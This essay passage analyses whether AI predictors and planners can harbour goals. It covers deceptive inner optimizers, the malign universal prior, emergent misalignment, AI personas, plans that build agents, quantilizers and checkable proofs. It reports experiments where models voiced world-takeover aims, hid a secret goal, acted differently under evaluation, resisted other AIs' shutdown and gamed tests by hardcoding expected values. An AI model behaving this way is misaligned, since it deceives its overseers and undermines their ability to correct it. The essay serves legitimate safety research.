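Goals might also form inside a predictor for two other reasons. First, training tends to favour compact solutions, and a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than a list of every turn in one long maze. Second, people wrote most of the training text, so a network that predicts what a negotiator will say next needs some model of how people pursue their aims. Training could lead the network to use that model to choose its own outputs.

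But a network that does a fixed amount of computation for each word has little time to search, and Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on time to favour ready-made rules of thumb. Training also changes the weights in small steps, so it may never produce a search process if a partly formed one is useless. The time limit matters less for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, because they can store intermediate results in the text.

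A predictor that searches need not have a goal for the world. It might search for the best explanation of a document and use that to predict the next sentence. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think any competent predictor will have to do something like this, because it can't model the whole world in detail and must choose what to focus on. They worry that such a search might find and run a harmful algorithm, which a predictor would have no reason to avoid, and that the predictor might treat the outside world as another resource it can rearrange to make its predictions accurate.

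They worry most about a deceptive inner optimizer, which would have some unrelated long-term goal and would predict well during training only so that training would not change that goal. The usual argument for expecting this is that human preferences are complicated, so a network would need a lot of information to encode them. A goal such as making paperclips takes much less to encode, and a capable network with that goal could work out what its trainers wanted to see.

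This argument is weaker for a predictor, because the goal of predicting the next word is also short to describe. Predicting text also gives a network less reason to learn about its own situation than many other tasks do, and the training objective never directly rewards planning ahead. Hubinger and colleagues conclude in the 2023 paper that predictors pose the easiest problem of this kind that they know of. That seems right when predictors are compared with systems trained to satisfy human preferences. But the argument depends on how much information different goals take up inside a network, which nobody can yet measure.

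### Predicting text that agents wrote

A predictor with no goal can still write the words of someone who has one. The writer known as janus developed this idea in 2022 as the simulator view, which distinguishes the network from the characters in the text it writes. The laws of physics govern a burglar's movements without having the burglar's aims. Similarly, a language model can continue a speech by a tyrant or by the tyrant's opponent, depending on the prompt.

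*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a version of Anthropic's Claude that had been through only the prediction stage. It is a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but he secretly wants it himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the network has to model what both of them want. The ambition is David's and ends with the story. The network has no lasting stake in his success, since it would write his downfall if that were the most likely ending.

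This is reassuring about the network, but its outputs could still be harmful. If the hospital manager's prompt makes a malicious consultant the most likely author, she will get malicious advice even though the predictor has no goal of harming her.

Hubinger and colleagues propose using predictors by carefully choosing which author they predict. On their account, a prompt establishes that a certain text exists, and the model predicts what would follow it. When they gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report", which refers to an AI safety research organisation, it wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. The model was no more capable the second time, but the new heading suggested a different kind of author. The claim to have a solution could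 still be false, because a prompt can specify only what the text looks like, not whether it is true.

The central worry in the 2023 paper is that asking for better work makes an AI author more likely. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 almost certainly had human players, but one in 2022 almost certainly had a computer playing. Suppose 20% of the candidate authors of a text are AIs, and a text of the requested quality has probability 0.5 from an AI and 0.01 from a human. By Bayes' rule,

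$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{quality}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.1}{0.108} \approx 93\%.$$

If humans and AIs were equally likely to produce the requested quality, the probability of an AI author would stay at 20%. Even if only 1% of the candidates were AIs, asking for higher quality would raise that probability to 34%.

Most AI authors may be harmless. If one in ten were malign and wrote as well as the others, the 93% would include about a 9% chance of a malign author. However, Hubinger and colleagues are considering requests far beyond what people can currently do, such as a complete solution to alignment within a year. A predictor might conclude that the most likely source of such a text is a superintelligent AI that wants to manipulate its readers. It would then write its best guess at the manipulation. The predictor could be dangerous without being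 superintelligent, just as nobody should trust a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

There is one small piece of evidence that models' predictions allow for AI authors. GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When the author line came at the start, the model named "Sophia" instead, which suggests that the article's text had made the model more likely to predict an AI author. But OpenAI had already trained this model to act as an assistant, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

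A user could ask about a world in which advanced AI is less likely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This works only up to a point, because the less likely the described events are, the more likely it is that an AI faked them. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that a malign AI already exists and could fake whatever the prompt describes. A disaster that had a 1% chance of happening is still much more likely to be real than faked, but for an event with a one-in-a-million chance, fakery is about 100 times as likely as the real thing.

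Feeding the model's answers back to it has a similar drawback, since a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. The model might also conclude that it wrote the text itself. Almost any continuation would then be a correct prediction, because the prediction would itself be the text being predicted.

Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but they would have to catch nearly all of it. Even then, the model might predict what people manipulated by an AI would write. The most defensible option in the 2023 paper is never to request work beyond what a group of very capable people could produce in good conditions. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this limits what their approach can achieve. They also point out that, without such precautions, the approach is safe only if the predictor assigns a low probability to malign AIs, in which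 case the world was probably going to be fairly safe anyway.

The basic calculation is hard to dispute for a pure predictor. It applies less clearly to a modern chatbot, which may treat a request for excellent work as an instruction rather than as evidence that an excellent document exists.

### Agents inside a hypothesis

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that even an ideal predictor could come under the influence of agents, without any AI-written text in its data. His argument is about the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which assigns a probability to every string of symbols. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a 2020 post by Mark Xu, explains, the definition starts with all computer programs that run without input and print strings. Each program $p$ gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length $\ell(p)$:

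$$P(x) \propto \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

To predict what a camera will record next, the predictor keeps every program whose output matches the recording so far and takes a weighted average of their predictions.

Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. These beings could work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could also work out which part of their own universe the program prints as its output. If they cared about what happened elsewhere, they could make that output match the camera's recording for a long time, then supply a false prediction when it would change a decision in their favour.

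The manipulators' program could be shorter than an honest one, even though the honest one seems simpler. An honest program has to specify both the laws of physics and which camera to read, and picking out one camera in a whole universe could take many bits. The manipulators' program only needs to specify a universe and a convenient place to read the output, because the beings inside choose the camera themselves. If this makes their program 10 bits shorter, it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight of the honest one.

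One reply is that the beings would have to guess which predictor to target and how to reach it, and that guessing would use up everything they had saved. Defenders of the argument answer that the beings would concentrate on predictors whose decisions matter and use whatever output channel was easiest to specify, rather than guess at random. Which side is right depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write, so it is hard to see how either could settle the question.

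Another reply, made in the sceptical post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the manipulation requires understanding the predictor well enough to control it with less computing power than it takes to run it. This is because the simulated beings have to fit inside a single hypothesis, so they have less computing power than the predictor that considers it. A commenter on the post answered that such gaps are common, because there are nearly always faster and slower ways to solve the same problem. The manipulators would need a more efficient method of prediction than the one they were trying to influence. That is possible in principle, but it makes the argument much less pressing for a language model with limited time for each word. A 2022 LessWrong post by Charlie Steiner accepts in its title that the prior is malign and adds, "It's not a big deal."

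Hubinger and colleagues describe a version of the problem that is closer to language models. A model must form some idea of where its data come from. If it considers every possible source, it may give some weight to a simulation run by a future malign AI, which could change the simulated data at any time. They would prefer a model with a fixed, physical idea of its source, such as a particular set of websites between certain dates. Careful prompting can't provide this, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. They therefore think developers would need to inspect the network's internal workings.

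In Christiano's argument, the goal is in one of the hypotheses the predictor considers, and better training wouldn't remove it. This could be a problem for LawZero too, because its ideal posterior starts from a prior that favours short theories. If those theories include manipulators with enough weight, bringing the Predictor closer to the ideal would also bring it closer to being manipulated. But LawZero's prior covers only causal theories, not every possible program, and nobody has shown that the argument applies to it.

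### What narrow fine-tuning changes

Experiments on language models show that training on one task can affect a model's behaviour on others, though they can't test Christiano's argument. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises a study in which Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that already behaved as safe assistants and fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were answers containing computer code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions. Some answers expressed a desire to hurt people or take over the world. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model made for programming.

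Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational material. Neither caused the broader change, so writing insecure code isn't enough on its own. The apparent reason for writing it also matters.

Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that a chatbot's answers come from a character called the Assistant, and that each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose the network initially gives a 1% probability to a malicious Assistant, which would put flawed code in half its answers, and 99% to an honest one, which would do so by mistake in 1% of them. If the network updated by Bayes' rule, one flawed answer would raise the probability of malice to 34%, and two would raise it to 96%. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but this shows how a few thousand lines of bad code could change a chatbot's behavior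 far beyond programming.

The same account predicts a remedy that works in practice. If the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, even an honest Assistant would supply it, so the flawed answer is no longer evidence of malice. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues report that models trained this way on the same insecure code don't become broadly misaligned. They also mention a model trained to use archaic names for birds, which went on to say that the United States has 38 states, as though it were writing in the nineteenth century. That is hard to explain as a new goal, but it makes sense if training had changed who seemed to be speaking.

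In these results, the harmful aim belongs to the character, and later training causes it. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, however, describes narrow fine-tuning as something that "erodes safety alignment", which suggests that the extra training may partly undo earlier safety training without having to create a new harmful character.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some evidence that the prediction stage matters too. Using only the models' internal activity on the evaluation questions before the narrow fine-tuning, they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This worked with both the instruction-trained model and the original model, which had only learned to predict text. The original network therefore seems to influence where the bad behaviour will appear, although it takes fine-tuning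 to bring it out.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the misaligned models' scores with those of the original predictors. The averages usually differed, so fine-tuning doesn't simply turn the assistant back into the original predictor. Fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and the evaluation questions, which is consistent with one broad change, such as a change of character. They also tried different learning schedules for one of the narrow tasks, but found no strong case of a model learning the task equally well while staying better aligned.

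A model has a learned goal only if its behaviour steers reliably toward an outcome, so a statement in its output that it wants to rule the world isn't enough to establish one. Most of this evidence concerns answers to questions. It shows that a harmful character can appear without anyone asking for one, which is a serious problem for a system that acts on its answers, but it doesn't show that the character would pursue a plan over many tasks.

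### Stories about AI in the training text

The text that models learn to predict includes many descriptions of AI systems, from research papers to science fiction. These descriptions can affect how a model behaves even if it never sees an example of the behaviour. In a 2023 experiment, which Marks and colleagues describe, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had not trained it on examples of doing so.

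Hua and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to the safety worry. They trained a version of Llama Nemotron, a language model, on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints to its Python code only when someone is evaluating it. (Type hints are optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects.) The model then added them when the researchers told it that it was under evaluation, or when it could infer this. Training it on documents that described it hiding its mistakes during evaluations might have produced that behaviour instead. One reason LawZero gives for its contextualized data is Anthropic's finding that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to reproduce it.

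The Pangolin model had learned a fact about a character, Pangolin, and used it when writing that character's lines. The experiments give no reason to think the network itself had come to prefer German.

A more alarming example comes from Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model. Marks and colleagues asked it what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and reasoned about how to keep this hidden. Paperclips are the standard example in discussions of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training encouraged that goal. Since the opening they wrote already mentioned a secret goal, the result is better evidence of what the model had learned about fictional AIs than of any goal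 it already had.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that the prediction stage gives models implicit goals. He mentioned experiments in which AI systems disobeyed their instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He found this hard to explain as a way to earn rewards, but a person might do the same for someone like themselves. Wiblin was surprised that Bengio emphasized this stage so much when companies are putting enormous effort into training models to be proactive agents. Bengio replied that he worried about both.

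Bengio may well be right that the behaviour comes from human text, but that doesn't mean the predictor itself has the goal. A network with no preference about shutdowns could produce the same actions if it predicted that the Assistant, like many people, would protect a colleague. In that case, changing the Assistant character might be a sufficient remedy, though the distinction makes little difference to whoever is trying to shut the system down.

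### The Assistant and the network behind it

Marks and colleagues call their general account the persona selection model. In this account, a network learns to simulate many characters during the prediction stage, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's post on the model says that human-like behaviour seems to be the default result of this process, and that developers don't have to work to instil it.

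Some of the evidence is in how chatbots describe themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These statements are natural for a network that bases the Assistant on people, though they would not help to please a user or earn a reward.

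Evidence also comes from inside the networks. Researchers can decompose a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to be active when a particular concept is present. Methods for finding features in a model trained only to predict text usually still work after further training, which suggests that the further training leaves most of the model's concepts in place. In one study, features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm were strongly active on text in which people showed those traits. When the researchers increased the activity of these features, the Assistant showed the same traits. This is better evidence than a chatbot's remarks about itself, because the researchers changed the features directly and observed the effect on behavior.

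None of these findings rules out a goal in the network behind the character. Marks and colleagues contrast two pictures of the network. It could be like an operating system that runs the Assistant without aims of its own, or like an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. They are unsure how complete their account is. Both pictures predict a convincing human-like Assistant in ordinary use, so more examples of human-like behaviour would do little to show which is right. Behaviour that served the same end across many characters would be more useful evidence, especially if it made no sense for any of them.

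Reinforcement learning could also turn a predictor into an agent. A model trained on human ratings may still be a predictor, now restricted to text that people would rate highly, or it may have become an agent that seeks high ratings. Hubinger and colleagues call the first possibility the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis, and think it plausible but uncertain. It could be false if training started with a network that predicts a helpful agent, then removed everything except the part that works out how to get results. It could also be false if the right helpful character took so much information to describe that an agent with a simple goal, which worked out for itself what the raters wanted, would be more compact.

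A mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues supports the hypothesis in some cases. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from the original predictor while they train it with rewards. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the original probability of an answer $x$, $r(x)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best-scoring model gives each answer a probability

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

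This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original predictor as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose the original model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the second earns 2 more points of reward. With $\beta = 1$, the second answer's probability rises to about 45%. With $\beta = 0.2$, it rises to over 99.9%, and the original predictor has almost no influence on the choice.

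The formula describes which answers a fully trained model would give, but not how the network would arrive at them. A deceptive agent and a predictor of a helpful character could give the same answers throughout training and behave differently afterwards. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that developers at the time used most of their computing power on the prediction stage, and they guessed that later training mainly brought out abilities that were already there. That guess is less certain for models that developers train extensively to complete long tasks, because the reward then favours whatever gets the task done, even if the original predictor would not have predicted it from the Assistant.

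## Does a good plan carry the danger with it, whoever carries it out?

A planner with no goals of its own can still write a plan that harms people when they follow it. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this possibility in online conversations in September 2021. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought developers might build systems that understood the world much better than people do but were much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He suggested a planner that writes plans for people to look at but never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked what standard the planner would use to pick those plans. If it designed molecular machines, he saw no obvious gain in safety from having people read the DNA sequences and retype them in an email to a laboratory instead of letting the planner send them directly.

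His reasoning applies to any plan that a search selects because it would work. The harder the task, the fewer plans score well, and a plan that works on a hard task has to allow for how suppliers, staff and rivals will react. Anyone who follows such a plan exactly brings about the outcome that the search picked, just as an agent executing it would.

To separate the danger of a plan from any question about minds, Yudkowsky imagined a broken time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or preferences, but if killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, its output will kill them.

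Ngo asked about a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But a user could describe the real world to it as its next hypothetical, and the same planner, unchanged, would then produce the dangerous plan. Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, expected some readers to object that describing a plan still differs from executing it. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from something dangerous.

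A person following a plan can stop halfway or change a step that looks wrong, which is the advantage Karnofsky claimed for tools in 2012. But she loses that advantage to the extent that she can't tell why the plan works.

### Harmful plans, new agents and planners with goals

People who argue that useful outputs bring agency back may mean that a plan itself is harmful, that carrying it out creates an agent, or that any system able to write it must have goals of its own.

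A plan can be harmful, a plan can create an agent, and a planner can have goals, and each of these can be true without the others. A plan that cuts the hospital's recorded waits by turning away the sickest patients is harmful but creates no agent. A plan to let an AI program run the booking system creates an agent, which may do no harm. A planner with a hidden goal could give the manager excellent advice for years. The remedies also differ. A careful reader may catch a harmful plan, and a ban on running the planner's code would block one way of creating an agent, but neither would reveal whether the planner has goals.

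Yudkowsky's time machine supports only the claim that plans can be harmful, since the machine has no goals and builds nothing.

### Why a plan that works might be harmful

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the forum writer Raemon paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He expects most of the plans near the top to involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost everything. He also expects most ways of acquiring them to conflict with human values, because specifying what people care about takes far more information than specifying "get whatever helps". This is instrumental convergence applied to plans, so it doesn't depend on anyone having built an agent. Wentworth concludes that the hard part is finding a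 plan that cures cancer and isn't hostile to people.

However, no planner draws evenly from all possible plans. A language model mostly proposes the kind of plan people write. Human plans for curing cancer involve acquiring resources, but usually by applying for grants. Wentworth's count matters more when a search goes far beyond what people would propose.

Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for every task. It clearly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to suppose that it succeeds for the galaxy, so its form alone can't show whether it succeeds for curing cancer. One commenter suggested danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world.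 Ngo asked why danger shouldn't start with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold.

A plan for winning at chess can be harmful if the planner may consider more than chess moves. One commenter imagined an oracle that advises its user to ask an opposing grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the user knows about his affair, and loses on purpose. A chess engine can't come up with this plan because it searches only through legal moves. Ngo answered that a more agentic system would win more reliably, but that a system doesn't need to be agentic to be very good at winning. The example suggests that limiting which options a planner can consider may protect people more than limiting how well it searches, but nobody can list all the acceptable options for a problem like curing cancer.

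### Plans that build agents

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that good plans create agents. A tool has to find the best plan that its controller can carry out, so it looks for the most effective use of the controller's money, energy and influence. The controller's resources also include the tool itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without making it explicit, for example by copying the tool's software into another design, or by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

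The hospital manager could easily get such a plan. Suppose a new rota would cut the average wait by 15 minutes, and letting the planner adjust the rota every hour would cut it by 35. The second option scores higher because hourly adjustments work better. Armstrong describes the tool as "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent, but his argument neither requires nor establishes a motive.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop would not create an agent, because an agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan to build an agent and then stop. Another reply was that the argument certainly holds in a toy example, but finding out how far it extends to real systems would take much longer.

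Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a text predictor that seems to lack everything an agent needs. It has no memory between runs, no wish to improve itself, and no more than about ten seconds' worth of human thought per answer. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short script that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to implement each idea, and runs all the code.

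The user in the story reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac writes that if he had run it, it might have crashed or placed many orders. But one of the many copies of the model might also have detected that the copies weren't coordinating. It could then have written a version of the script that kept records, summarised its progress and shut down the less organised copies. The programs around the model would then form an agent, though the model itself would be no cleverer than before and would still have no goals.

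Veedrac then has the user forbid the model to call itself, and the model recommends using a different one for the job. When the user asks only for advice about a paperclip factory, the model helps him invent self-replicating machines, which anyone could then misuse by sending them the wrong instructions. This example supports a different claim from the script example, because the invention itself is dangerous even if no agent runs it.

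The opening of the story is quite believable. The script is a small scaffold, and a model that has read about scaffolds could suggest one for the same reason it suggests a shop. The later steps are less believable because they require each ten-second answer to produce working code, the computer to run that code without restriction, and nobody to be able to intervene. One critic complained that Veedrac's essay started from a strong intuition and then presented elaborate explanations of it as an argument. That seems a fair criticism of the conclusion that all models will eventually kill people by means of agents, which the story illustrates but doesn't prove.

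### Does planning far ahead require wanting something?

Neither the time machine nor Veedrac's predictor has goals, so the claim that a good planner must have them needs separate support. One argument is based on what long tasks require. Suppose a system has to get a new hospital wing built over five years, and the contractor goes bankrupt, the price of steel doubles and the council rejects the design. To finish, the system must keep finding new ways to reach the same target instead of turning to something else after each setback. If wanting an outcome means reliably steering toward it, with no implication about feelings, then being good at long tasks is almost the same as wanting something.

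The target needn't be the one developers chose, as with the agent that gathered keys and ignored the chests. The argument is also worrying for oversight, because a system that is good at getting round obstacles may treat the manager as another obstacle if she tries to cancel the new wing.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies similar reasoning to current systems. It argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that longer tasks require more initiative. It cites METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete and has found that this length is growing exponentially. This is suggestive, but METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and some long tasks involve a lot of work without requiring much persistence in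 the face of surprises.

The argument from long tasks is also much stronger for a system that builds than for one that advises. A planner has to foresee obstacles, but the manager can supply the persistence by coming back every month to ask what to do next. The planner could answer each question without preferring a new wing to a car park, and the manager may be the one steering the hospital toward the new wing. If developers rewarded the planner for projects that people eventually finished, they would be much more likely to train that persistence into its weights.

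Yudkowsky had another reason for expecting trouble inside the planner. He argued that training a system to drive red cars very well would also give it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. Similarly, he expected training on hard scientific problems to produce general methods for finding actions with the desired effects, and those methods would also work for manipulating people. This suggests that the planner would have abilities it could use to pursue a bad goal, if it acquired one or somebody gave it one, but it doesn't show that the planner has goals.

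Ngo thought people overestimate how closely these abilities go together because humans have them all. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and competition with other people, and hardly at all for science. A machine with a different history might therefore surpass people at science while remaining worse at seizing power. He imagined a system trained on experiments lasting hours or days that would lose track of what it was doing after a month. Yudkowsky doubted that such a limit would last. He recalled that developers had trained a language model on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words), and it then handled passages of about 4,000.

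AI's track record partly supports Ngo. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* points out that AI has met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't have predicted that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, would arrive before human-level generality. But he thought that designing useful molecular machines would require different kinds of thinking from predicting protein shapes, and he didn't know how to build a system that could do only that design work.

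### Can people read the plans and reject the bad ones?

The simplest safeguard is for the manager to read a plan before anyone acts on it. Raemon cautions that the manager may be unable to tell good plans from bad ones, and may have to read a great many before finding a good one.

The second doubt makes the first much more serious. Suppose a reviewer approves every good plan and catches 99% of the bad ones. If half the plans are good, about 99% of those approved will be good. If only one plan in 1,000 is good, the reviewer will approve about ten bad plans for every good one, so only about 9% of those approved will be good. Whether reading the plans is enough therefore depends on where they come from as well as the reviewer's skill.

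Training the planner on the reviewer's decisions would reduce the number of obviously bad plans, but it could also make matters worse. Yudkowsky pointed out that a planner selected for getting approval is still searching for an outcome, which is now that somebody presses "approve". Ngo hoped that training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on influencing the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system that could design molecular machines. He may be right about such a system, but in one that schedules nurses, the 1% would probably produce only a few flattering sentences.

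Ngo also suggested letting the planner give only a short, general description of its plan, which would leave less room for hidden details. Yudkowsky joked that he could safely write a program that told Ngo to save the world, but he argued that a short plan is valuable only if it was hard to find. In that case, the user is relying on a search she can't see. If the planner tells the manager to close one ward on Tuesdays, she can understand the instruction without knowing why it should work or whom it might hurt.

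She can often get around this by trying the plan in one department for a month and comparing the results. A trial protects her when she can reverse the plan and its effects appear quickly, but much less when the plan does its damage slowly or only once the whole hospital has adopted it.

### Staying close to what people would do

Developers could instead train planners on human plans and ask only for plans that a capable group of people might have written. Hubinger and colleagues recommended a similar limit for predictors. Human-like plans would be easier to understand, and people already have some idea of how often they go wrong.

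Yudkowsky objected that such a plan wouldn't be powerful enough. He was looking for a way to stop everyone from building an AI system that could destroy the world, and he thought that if an ordinary human plan could do this, people could already be carrying it out. *AGI Ruin*, his later list of reasons for pessimism, says there is no visible option of everybody "retreating to only solve safe weak problems". Rohin Shah (2022), summarising the conversations in his newsletter, describes the plans at issue as "high-impact, world-rewriting". So even if Yudkowsky is right about those plans, it doesn't follow that a plan for shorter waits carries the same danger. His objection to modest plans is mainly that they won't stop somebody else from asking for a more ambitious one.

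### Quantilizers

We can quantify how far a planner departs from human plans. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), announced a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. Its example of what can go wrong is a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if this causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, limits how strongly the system selects for its goal.

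A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans that experienced hospital managers write. It ranks these by its own score, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one at random, in proportion to how common each plan was in the original distribution. With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the best 1%. With $q = 1$, it imitates the managers, and as $q$ approaches zero, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring plan.

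The safety argument takes two lines. Let $P_0(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ in the trusted distribution and $P_q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding all but a fraction $q$ of the distribution can make each remaining plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $h(a)$ is the harm that a plan would do, which is never negative, then

$$P_q(a) \le \frac{P_0(a)}{q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_a P_q(a)\,h(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P_0(a)\,h(a).$$

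Suppose one trusted plan in a million would cause a disaster. With $q = 0.01$, the chance that the quantilizer picks a disastrous plan is at most one in 10,000, even if the score wrongly ranks the disastrous plans highest. A system that always picks the highest-scoring plan has no such limit, because it picks a disastrous plan whenever one scores highest.

The manager can easily build a rough quantilizer by drawing 100 plans at random from the trusted distribution and taking the best. The chance that any of the 100 is disastrous is also at most one in 10,000. A tiny $q$ requires drawing very many samples, though, and a contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

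The guarantee also weakens quickly as people ask for more. If only one trusted plan in a billion would cure a certain disease, $q$ has to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to have a good chance of finding it. The upper limit on the same one-in-a-million risk is then 1,000, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Risk also adds up with repeated use, so 10,000 choices with a risk of one in 10,000 each could produce one disaster on average. If the system quantilizes each step of a ten-step plan separately with $q = 0.01$, a disastrous sequence could become up to $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ times as likely as it was among the managers' plans.

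Most of the safety therefore comes from the trusted distribution. A language model that imitates managers may make mistakes that managers don't. The managers' habits may also change. In 2015, few hospital plans would have included putting an AI agent in charge of bookings, but many might now, so a quantilizer could suggest building one without any unusual selection. The method also doesn't help if the network that generates the plans has a goal of its own, because its plans would not come from the distribution that people meant to trust.

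### Answers that a simple program can check

A few kinds of answer are safe to accept from an untrusted source. In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would immediately make producing one the main line of research. He thought a fairly shallow system might manage it by memorising patterns of proof and searching widely, without learning to think about the world. But he wasn't certain this would work, because human mathematics is full of goals, with people proving smaller results in order to reach larger ones.

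AI systems can now produce such proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from Astra, a then unreleased model. Quartz (2026) reported that each of the ten problems had been open for at least ten years. OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript along with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer program check every step. Lean users mark unproved steps with the word "sorry", and Quartz reported that the ten proofs contained none. OpenAI said that the model had generated the mathematical arguments and that its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean versions. In early September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported OpenAI's claims about Astra's results in fields including group theory, coding theory and lattice cryptography.

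Lean makes it unnecessary to trust whoever wrote a proof, because its checker would reject a false proof even if a malicious system submitted it. Failed attempts also do little harm. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution, but Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If only one attempt in 50 worked, each solution would have cost up to $100,000, but the 49 failures wouldn't have misled anyone.

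People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they care about. Once they turn to the 249-page manuscript to understand a proof, they are again reading text that the checker hasn't approved. Yudkowsky's suggestion depended on not having to explain the theorems to people.

A valid proof can also be dangerous. A proof that a widely used encryption scheme is easy to break would pass the checker just as a harmless one would. Willison mentions in his post that Anthropic had used a Claude model to find cryptographic weaknesses days before. A valid proof doesn't show that the system behind it has no goals, either. Astra is a general-purpose model, so its success doesn't test Yudkowsky's idea of a system that knows only mathematics.

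Even in mathematics, most proofs are written in ordinary prose and have no formal version. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge in February 2026, and said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Software has weaker checkers. Developers can test a program, but it can pass the tests without doing its job. *Aren't AIs just tools?* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, sometimes wrote code that just returned the values the tests expected. Such code passes because the tests cover only a limited number of cases. Requiring a proof that the program works in every case would rule it out, but somebody would first have to define "works" exactly.

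Nobody can write that definition for most of what the hospital manager wants to know. Even with such a definition, a checker that looked only at the plan couldn't tell how nurses would respond to a new rota or whether a clinic would find enough staff. Someone has to predict those things or try the plan and see. When the planner is better at predicting than anyone who could check it, the manager again has to trust the planner.

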